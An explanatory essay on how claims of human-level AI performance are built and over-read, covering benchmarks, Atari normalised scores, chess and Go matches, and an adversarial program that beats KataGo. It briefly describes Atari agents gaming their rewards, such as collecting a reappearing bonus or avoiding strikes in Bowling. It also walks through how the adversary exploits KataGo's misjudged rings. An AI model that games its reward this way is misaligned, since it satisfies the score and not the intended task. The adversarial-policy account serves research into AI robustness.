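# Comparing AI with human performance, and how demonstrations are over-read

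## What a claim of human-level performance compares

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic streamed its language model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Press reports called the play sub-human, while Anthropic presented it as progress. Both could be right, because the press compared Claude with people who finish the game, many of them children, and Anthropic compared it with earlier versions of Claude, which had got much less far.

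Researchers have compared computer programs with people since artificial intelligence began in the 1950s. They have often used games, because games have rules, scores and people who already play them. Many comparisons now rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that companies and the media cite benchmark scores when they claim that AI has surpassed humans. People usually describe the result of a comparison as sub-human, human-level or superhuman. These terms have no definite meaning unless someone specifies which people the system was compared with, on what task, and how performance was scored.

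### The parts of the claim

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives a notation for the machine's side of the comparison. A task, such as solving mazes, consists of many instances (the individual mazes), some of which come up more often than others. A system π given an instance μ produces a response R(π, μ), for example 1 for a solved maze and 0 for an unsolved one. Because the response may vary between attempts, Burden defines the system's performance on that instance as the expected value of the response, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. Averaging ψ over the instances, weighted by how often each comes up, gives a score for the whole task.

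A claim of human-level performance compares a system's average result with the average result of a chosen group of people. That group is the reference population, and its measured result is the human baseline. A complete claim states the task, the reference population, the conditions, the measure and the number of trials. The conditions include what the player can see, how much time and practice it gets, and which tools it may use.

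For a language model, the conditions also include the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The model itself takes in text, and often images, and outputs text, so it cannot press a button directly. In a video game, the harness might send the model a picture of the screen, keep a file of notes and turn the model's written choice into a button press. A game score therefore reflects the performance of both the model and the harness.

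An invented example shows how much each part matters. A maze-solving program attempts 100 printed mazes of 20 by 20 squares, with one minute for each and the whole maze in view. Adults with no special practice attempt 100 such mazes under the same conditions. The program solves 90 and the adults solve 80. Each later row of the table changes only one thing from this example.

| What changes | Program | People | Program compared with people |
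|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% solved | 80% solved | Above |
| Task: mazes of 60 by 60 squares | 45% solved | 60% solved | Below |
| Reference population: winners of puzzle contests | 90% solved | 99% solved | Below |
| Conditions: ten minutes for each maze | 91% solved | 98% solved | Below |
| Measure: average time on the solved mazes | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | Twenty times as fast |
| Trials: one maze each | Solved or not | Solved or not | Usually a tie |

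Every row is true of the same program. The last row follows from the original success rates. When each side tries one maze, both succeed 72% of the time and both fail 2% of the time, so about three in four contests are ties, and the person wins another 8%. Even with 100 mazes a side, the ten-point gap has a standard error of five points. A gap of two standard errors is about the smallest that statisticians conventionally accept as a real difference. With 20 mazes a side, the standard error is 11 points and the gap could easily be luck.

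People who work alongside AI systems seem to notice this dependence. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* reports interviews with journalism and communication students. One student had spent two and a half hours on a news story, then compared it with three AI versions that took seconds, and conceded that the AI did better at standardised news writing. Students judged differently where the work required knowledge of a community or of facts that nobody could fully put into a prompt.

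Published comparisons are often vaguer than the maze table, usually about the human participants. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observe that studies may leave out how many people took part or how expert they were. They ask researchers to plan for differences between people and algorithms, such as people tiring over many trials. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly complains that critics examine the machine's score closely but rarely ask how the human equivalent was selected and scored. He worries in particular about critics who measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

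### Getting further and getting to the end

In the Pokémon disagreement, Anthropic was talking about relative improvement, or how much better a model does than an earlier one on the same task. Much of the press reaction was about absolute completion, or whether and how often a model finishes the whole task. On a long task, a model can do much better than an earlier one and still rarely or never finish.

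Suppose a model plays a game with 20 obstacles in a row and passes each with probability p. If passing one obstacle doesn't affect its chance of passing the next, and a single failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is p²⁰. The table also gives the average number of obstacles the model passes before the run ends, and its chance of finishing if the rules allow one retry at each obstacle.

| Chance of passing each obstacle (p) | Average obstacles passed | Chance of finishing, no retries | Chance of finishing, one retry each |
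|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 36% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 18.0 | 82% | 99.8% |

A new model that scores 0.90 where the old one scored 0.80 gets twice as far and is ten times as likely to finish, but it still fails in 88 runs out of 100. A developer can truthfully report the improvement, and a critic can truthfully report the failure rate. The smaller gain from 0.95 to 0.99, further down the table, matters more for completion because it takes the model from failing in most runs to finishing most of them.

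A completion figure means little without the retry rule. With one retry, the model at 0.90 does as well as the model at 0.99 does without one. With unlimited retries, any model with p above zero eventually finishes, after 20/p attempts on average, which is 25 attempts at 0.80 and just over 20 at 0.99. Completion then no longer separates a good model from a mediocre one, and the number of attempts, or the time they take, is more informative. If every failure instead sends the player back to the start, the model at 0.80 needs about 87 runs on average and the model at 0.90 about eight. *Pokémon Red* is fairly forgiving because a player who loses a battle goes back to an earlier safe point and keeps most of what the game has awarded so far.

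The independence assumption is false for real games. If a single skill decided every obstacle, a model would pass either all of them or none, and the model at 0.90 would finish 90% of the time. Obstacles also differ in difficulty, which matters more when interpreting a failure. A model that always passes 19 of the 20 obstacles and can never pass the other has an average pass rate of 95%. Its chance of finishing is zero, however many times it retries, whereas the simple formula gives 36%.

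### Shown once, or tested

An observer has to estimate the probabilities in these tables, and a single public run is a poor way to do so. A demonstration is a performance put on for others, often one run under conditions its makers chose. An evaluation is a test with a stated protocol, repeated trials and a scoring rule the testers fixed beforehand.

A video of a completed game shows that this model, in this harness, can complete the game, but not how often it does. The model that finishes 12% of its runs has a 73% chance of finishing at least once in ten, so a company that makes ten runs in private will probably have a complete one to publish. A single failed run is also weak evidence, since even the model at 0.99 fails 18% of the time. A live stream is better than an edited video because viewers see the failures, but it still covers very few trials, and often nobody has decided in advance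 what would count as doing well.

Burden argues that repeated trials matter because testers use evaluation to predict how a system will do on instances outside the test. He imagines a chess computer that beats a world champion and loses to an amateur. The win would be real but a bad guide to the computer's next game. Burden therefore prefers tests that estimate an underlying capability to tests that only report a success rate. Swapping in easier mazes, for example, raises a system's success rate but doesn't change the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. To estimate a capability this way, testers must understand what makes one task harder than another, and for open-ended tasks they often do not.

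### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because infants and animals cannot explain what they know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) proposes that AI researchers borrow the distinction psychologists use between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. Firestone uses "competence" to mean a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and "performance" to mean what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows that the past tense is "swam".

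Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not require a machine to "know" anything. Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study language models watch for the first kind of case but mostly forget the second.

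Firestone's article is also mainly about hidden ability. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that poor control of their hands was hiding what they knew. He argues that a machine's failure may likewise hide an ability, so before concluding that the machine lacks it, researchers should make the constraints on machine and human comparable and see whether the difference remains.

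In several experiments, an apparent difference between people and image-recognition networks shrank when the two were tested under more similar conditions. The networks can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to see. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of such networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. An altered picture of a cat then looked like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance. Zhou and Firestone used patterns of visual noise that networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". The networks have to pick from a fixed list and cannot answer that the picture shows nothing. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

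Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen changed only the practice allowed, in the terms of the maze table, by putting a few worked examples into the models' prompts. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

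Unequal constraints can also make a machine look more capable than it is. Firestone says much less about this, but he notes that game-playing systems have often had a constant view of the whole map and faster reactions than any person. He mentions these advantages to explain why the systems' play looked so strange to experts. They can also raise a system's score, and people who see the machine win may credit it with better strategy when part of the margin came from speed.

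Firestone answers the objection that a defender can always blame a failure on one more constraint by pointing out that a fair test sometimes confirms the difference. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, and he still did not acquire its grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit in networks without feedback connections, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. These networks are now outdated, but the case for Firestone's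 procedure does not depend on them.

It is harder to decide which constraints are superficial. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average people at letter-string analogies, where the solver sees how one string of letters changes and applies the same change to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they scrambled the order of the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards this reply. It is fair up to a point, but it depends on the judgement that counting is not part of analogical reasoning, and we can't test that judgement with the scores. Many practical decisions don't require an answer. An employer who must use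 a model without the extra tool needs to know how it performs that way more than what it could do under ideal conditions.

### The first-step fallacy

Audiences read a result as evidence of where the field is heading, as well as of what a model can do now. The best-known objection to this is more than half a century old. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his description of it as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same habit in the reception of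 the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody announced as a step towards much more general AI.

A model's pass rate on the first eight of the 20 obstacles is evidence about the ninth only if the ninth resembles them. Dreyfus thought that common sense was a different kind of obstacle for AI, and that success on other obstacles would do nothing to remove it.

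Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968) accused Dreyfus of fallacies in return. The most damaging evidence against Dreyfus came later, when some first steps did lead to their goal. Chess programs of the early 1960s played poorly, but their successors kept searching through possible moves, faster and deeper, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. That progress was continuous, but its goal was winning at chess. The language models of the 2020s came from a different line of work, training neural networks on text, so Deep Blue's success gives little support to the people who hailed it as the start of a revolution in general AI.

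*The First-Step Fallacy*, by Bergstrom and West, applies Dreyfus's objection to the AI industry's promises. Its first example is the assurance that language models cannot do mathematics yet but will only get better. Large AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Mitchell acknowledges in The Yale Review, but she adds that systems that excel at advanced problems sometimes fail at elementary ones.

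This does not make the original inference sound, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Bergstrom and West are right to object to the word "inevitable", since early gains did not guarantee the later ones. But the sceptic's argument also has a gap. Stuart Dreyfus's monkey analogy is convincing because everyone knows how far trees reach, and nobody in the 1960s had comparable knowledge about computer programs. Someone who predicts that a method will stop short needs some evidence about the obstacle that will stop it, just as someone who predicts success needs evidence that the later obstacles resemble those the method has already passed.

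## Atari games and the human-normalised score

In February 2015 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published a paper in *Nature* whose title claimed "human-level control". The paper presented DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary for the public, reported that DQN had reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in more than half of 49 games (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015). Most later comparisons of machines and people on Atari games use the same kind of percentage, so whether AI has surpassed people at these games depends largely on how researchers calculate that percentage.

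### How DQN learned

DQN learns by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow, which here are the points it scores. A neural network receives the last four frames of the screen and gives each possible joystick action a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the future points the program will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. If the action earns r points and leads to situation s′, training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the points just earned plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is 0.99 so that later points count for slightly less. During learning, the program mostly takes the action with the highest value but sometimes takes a random one to discover new options.

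DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games, and gave the program only the screen, the score and the available actions. That generality was a large part of the achievement. However, DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that played *Breakout* had no training on *Pong*.

Each network trained on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human scores came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, which is why *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them a two-hour baseline.

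### From game scores to a percentage

A good score is a few hundred points in *Breakout* and tens of thousands in *Video Pinball*, so raw scores cannot be averaged across games. DeepMind put them on a common scale, the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of a program that presses buttons at random. Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. The examples below use the scores that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) lists for DQN, with up to five minutes of play per attempt.

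| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Fishing Derby* | −91.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 94% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

In *Video Pinball*, DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester. Its normalised score is about ten times that ratio because the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button, which almost never completes such a series, so it had no rewards to learn from.

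DeepMind defined performance comparable to the professional tester's as at least 75% of the tester's margin over random play, and 29 of the 49 games meet that threshold. With a threshold of 100%, the count falls to 23, slightly under half, and with 50% it rises to 37. DeepMind stated its threshold openly, and reaching it is a respectable result. But the claim about "more than half" of the games would fail at 100%, and the paper's title doesn't indicate this.

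DQN's score also depended on where each game started. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that always starts from the same point might succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. In a harder test, researchers started DQN from 100 different points in a human expert's games and let it play for up to 30 minutes, longer than in the standard test. Its median score fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, though the longer time limit may account for part of the fall.

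News coverage usually omitted these conditions. When van Hasselt and colleagues improved DQN, the chip maker NVIDIA covered their work under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Can Beat Humans at 31 Atari Games*. Their program did score above 100% in 31 of the 49 games, but 100% was the score of a tester with two hours of practice.

### Mean, median and the worst games

Researchers usually reduce a long list of percentages to a mean or a median. Suppose an agent scores 2,000%, 150%, 90%, 40% and 5% in five games. Its mean is 457% and its median is 90%, yet it beats the tester in only two games. If it doubles its best score to 4,000%, the mean rises to 857%, although the agent has improved only at a game in which it already beat the tester. The median stays at 90%, but it would also stay there if the two lowest scores fell to zero.

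A few very high scores raised DQN's mean human-normalised score well above its median. Over the 49 games, the mean was 241% and the median was 93.5%. *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout* made up 47% of the sum of the scores, and without them the mean would have been about 136%.

The formula gives most weight to the games in which the tester did badly, because it divides the agent's points by the tester's margin over random play. That margin has little to do with how well a person could play. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tester scored −4,337 in *Skiing*, where random play scores −17,098 and the best possible score is −3,272. A perfect player would therefore get only 108% in *Skiing*, while DQN got 2,539% in *Video Pinball* with no sign that its play was close to perfect. Passing 100% requires near-perfect play in *Skiing* but only slightly better than random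 play in *Video Pinball*.

Badia and colleagues also report a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. The invented agent above would have a capped mean of 67%. An agent can reach 100% on this measure only by matching or beating the tester in every game, so its weakest games matter most.

### World records in place of the tester

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with the best human scores they could find, which were world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game scores. On DeepMind's scale, the median record was about 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder beat random play by about 44 times the tester's margin.

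They then rescored Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN. Against the tester, Rainbow had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. Against the records, the same scores gave a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow exceeded the human baseline in two games. The percentages fell only because the reference population, in the terms of the maze example, had changed.

Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under stricter rules. A quarter of the time, at random, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that memorised sequences would fail. The agent also had to choose among all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in a given game, and received no special signal when it lost a life. Its median score fell to 2.6%.

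Time limits also affect comparisons with human records. People set many of these records over several hours, but researchers usually stopped agents after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as *Atlantis*, the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. With no limit on playing time, Rainbow beat the human record in three games, and an improved version did so in four.

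Several of Rainbow's failures had identifiable causes. Its training treated every reward larger than one point as one point, so in *Bowling* it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In *River Raid* agents shot fuel tanks for points when they could have collected the fuel and played for longer. In *Bank Heist* the agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out. People bring knowledge to these games that the agents lacked, such as that vehicles need fuel to keep moving.

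These results refute the claim that Rainbow was better than the best people at Atari. But Rainbow may have covered more than 4.2% of the distance to expert skill, because modest gains in reliability can produce very large gains in points. For example, if a player scores steadily until it dies, halving its chance of dying each minute doubles its average score. The comparison also puts Rainbow at a disadvantage, because Toromanoff and colleagues averaged an agent's score over 100 games, whereas a world record is one person's best game. Most record holders would probably average well below 100% on this scale.

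### Agent57 and the price in practice

DeepMind's Agent57, which Badia and colleagues presented in 2020, was the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games of an enlarged set. It handled games like *Montezuma's Revenge* by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. A separate controller learned how much exploration each game needed and how far ahead to count rewards. *Skiing* required counting rewards far ahead because the agent learns its result, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, only at the end of the run.

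Agent57 was not the best agent of its time by the usual averages. The table compares it with MuZero, another DeepMind agent, and with a version of the older agent R2D2 that Badia and colleagues had given a similar controller.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 51 of 57 |
| R2D2 with controller | 5,462% | 2,358% | 96.9% | 54 of 57 |
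| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 57 of 57 |

The mean and the median rank the three agents in the same order, and the last two columns rank them in the reverse order. MuZero scored 27,469% in *Beam Rider* and did no better than random play in *Venture*. Someone choosing an agent for a new game, without knowing what kind of game it would be, might reasonably prefer Agent57.

Agent57 beat the human tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of continuous play. In *Skiing*, it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. That is roughly 180,000 times the tester's two hours of practice, whereas DQN had needed about 460 times as much practice as the tester.

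However, two hours understates the tester's preparation. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a person who sits down to *Breakout* already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall, while DQN started with only the pixels and the score. An adult also has decades of experience with moving objects and probably with other games, so no count of hours makes the comparison equal. The program's far longer practice does not count against how well the finished program plays, but it is the main evidence against the claim that the program learns as people do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it surpasses people in both final performance and learning efficiency.

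Researchers have since reduced the practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent called MEME, which scored about 41,000 in *Alien* after 200 million frames. After a billion frames, Agent57 had scored about 3,100, less than half the tester's score. If "200x faster" is relative to Agent57's 78 billion frames, MEME needed the equivalent of about 75 days of play, still some 900 times as long as the tester practised.

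The Atari 100k benchmark removes this difference by allowing an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean score of 162% and a median of 77% for its agent, TWISTER. With roughly equal practice at the games themselves, TWISTER scored above the tester on average but below in at least half of the games. A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, makes efficiency part of the score by counting actions.

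### The case for a modest, fixed baseline

Badia and colleagues knew of the world-record results and still used the tester's scores as their baseline. They concede that this baseline may underestimate what people can do, but defend it as a mark of "reasonable performance" across the games. A fixed baseline also lets researchers compare an agent from 2026 with one from 2015. If each laboratory recruited its own players, nobody could tell whether a higher percentage came from a better agent or a weaker player.

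The arithmetic supports this defence for comparisons between agents in a single game. If agents A and B play the same game, the ratio of their normalised scores is (A − random) / (B − random). The human score cancels out, so a weak tester doesn't affect a claim of relative improvement. The tester does affect a mean across several games, because their margin over random play in each game determines that game's weight, but everyone who uses the same baseline at least uses the same weights. Whether 100% means "human-level" and anything higher means "superhuman", however, depends on how skilled the tester was.

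*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still defines a human-normalised score of 100% as human-level performance and takes higher scores to suggest superhuman ability, despite its title.

The baseline also varies between papers, which weakens any defence that relies on it being fixed. *ANO* (2026) takes most of its human scores from DeepMind's 2015 paper but has to use another source for three games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes its human scores as DeepMind's fixed references and gives 12.1 for *Boxing*. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who also say that they use DeepMind's numbers, give 4.3. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists 12.1 among human scores for a test with 30 minutes of play, so papers are probably using two different lists of scores under the same name.

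The choice of list affects an agent's normalised score and can change whether it counts as human-level. DQN's score in *Boxing* is 1,708% with one list and about 600% with the other. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the tester's score is 15,693 on the older list and 6,952 on the newer one, so an agent that scored 6,952 would be at 100% of human level by the newer list and 43% by the older.

### Atari in 2025 and 2026

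*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the best Atari agent, LBC, has a mean score of 11,236% against the tester and 76.67% against world records. Rainbow's mean against world records was 24.1% in 2019, so the gap to the best human scores has narrowed, although test conditions differ between studies. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that "superhuman" is accurate only against the two-hour baseline.

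*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models that take in both images and text, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. The models had no training specific to the test. Each received written rules for the game and played ten 30-second runs. The game paused while the model worked out its next moves, so the model did not need the quick reactions that a human player does.

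For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also run agents trained only on that game. These agents ranked first in 14. The ranking included no human players, and newer versions of the models have since been released, so we cannot tell from it whether current models play better or worse than a person. It does show that Agent57's record applied only to agents trained for years on each game. If the record had meant that AI in general had mastered Atari, the much newer and more versatile models should have done better.

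Fu and colleagues traced part of the weakness to difficulty following motion. They showed several models short sequences of frames and asked questions such as which way an object was moving. The models answered between 47% and 74% correctly. Most did better when they only had to identify or locate objects in a single frame. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as still to the chicken's right after the car had passed to the left.

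## Chess and Go: what a match victory showed

In chess and Go, a program can play the best people directly, so comparing them doesn't require a formula to put their scores on a common scale. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in New York. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Neither match was long enough to prove that the machine was already the stronger player, but later programs became far stronger than any person at both games. In 2022, researchers found that a very weak program could beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo, in almost every game.

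### What the scores established

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. IBM then upgraded the computer, and the rematch was level until Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Two equally strong players who draw half their games on average would each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The result showed that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

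Results over the next few years support this. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with a program called Deep Fritz. He won two games by playing for slow advantages that were too far ahead for the program's search to reach. By the end of 2003, two more matches between leading players and programs had also been drawn. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won decisively in 2005 and 2006. The 2006 match, against Kramnik, was the last major one.

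AlphaGo's 4–1 score is somewhat stronger evidence, but a player only as strong as its opponent would do at least as well in about 19% of five-game matches. Later programs provided better evidence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A player only as strong as those professionals would manage that about once in a million attempts. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, and its developers have trained it much further since.

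### How people reacted

Some reactions to AlphaGo concerned only Go. Lee called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) cites this remark alongside KataGo's later losses. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of those losses, says that after the match "everyone agreed that the era of human Go dominance was over". Deep Blue had prompted broader claims, including the announcements of progress towards general AI that Mitchell collected.

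The Chinese press followed AlphaGo's match intensely, and the match also reached the front page of The New York Times. Researchers who compared Chinese and American newspapers found that the Chinese ones were more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, even though both were reporting the same games. The researchers attributed this to cultural differences and to what Go means in each country. The comparison covers only what journalists wrote, and readers may have seen AlphaGo differently.

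Go players' newsletters and forum posts from 2016 to 2020 show them adapting to AlphaGo and trying to build an alternative to it. Volunteers and independent researchers reproduced DeepMind's methods in programs that anyone could download, including Leela Zero and KataGo. Players now practise against KataGo and use it to analyse their games. Because KataGo is open, researchers could also test it far more thoroughly than Lee Sedol could test AlphaGo in five games.

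### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring feature of AI research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. AI researchers who mention the effect are often complaining that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence. But a critic may have changed it after learning from the machine's success that the task required less intelligence than everyone had thought.

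Chess supports the second explanation well. Before computers, only people played at Kasparov's level, and they could also hold a conversation or learn a new card game, so it was reasonable to assume that whatever made someone good at chess also helped with much else. Deep Blue was a specialised machine that played chess better than almost anyone but could do nothing else that a chess champion can do. Anyone who concluded in 1997 that winning at chess does not require general intelligence was responding to new evidence.

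The same conclusion would be goalpost-moving if the critic would have reached it no matter what the machine turned out to be like. One way to check is to ask critics beforehand which result would change their minds and what else they would expect a machine with that result to be able to do, since a critic who never commits to an expectation can discount every success. A critic who says that chess requires general intelligence should expect a champion program to be good at other things, and has a reason to revise the claim about chess if the program isn't.

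Experimental evidence also suggests that news about AI changes people's standards. The psychologists Santoro and Monin sorted 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those that people think only humans have, such as personality and morality. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or how remarkable trees are, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that machines seem to lack.

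The experiment shows that standards move after news of AI progress, but it does not show whether the reaction is defensive or reasonable. The shift away from what machines can do looks like goalpost-moving, but the question was about being human, and "essential" can mean "what sets people apart", so a reader who has just learned that machines use logic has a sensible reason to look elsewhere. For chess and Go, the way the programs play is more informative. The later discoveries about KataGo are especially useful because they show what a program can lack and still beat professionals.

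### A weak program that beats KataGo

The Go program KataGo is a close counterpart to Burden's imagined chess computer, which beats a world champion and loses to an amateur. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead along the most promising lines. The number of visits is roughly how many future positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

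Researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games, so training made it better at beating KataGo but did little to improve its Go in general. It could run any position through KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's internal workings. In the games themselves, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

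A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules its developers had configured it to use. The adversary won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary. This one exploited a different weakness, and its attack also worked against the original KataGo using a great deal of search.

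| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it soon becomes impractically slow. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo, with a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. When they gave it a billion visits for each position, it still chose a losing move in all five.

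The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Beating a champion therefore doesn't guarantee that a player can beat everyone the champion beats. People normally assume it does, which is why a match against a champion seems so informative.

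### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups are in danger, because a move spent protecting a safe group is wasted.

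The adversary begins by placing a few stones, often in a small square, that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones form a ring that connects back to itself. The adversary then builds a wall around the outside, and the ring begins to run out of adjacent empty points. A player with a few months' experience might see the danger and save the ring with one move. KataGo's network still rates its position as winning, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring.

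In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started its small square at move 20 and began encircling KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until very late and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

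Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring was responsible. They took positions with a complete ring and broke it by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. This did not change the best moves or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble judging such groups, which are normally very rare. If so, few rings appeared in the games KataGo played against itself, and it had little to learn from.

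Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy against several leading Go programs.

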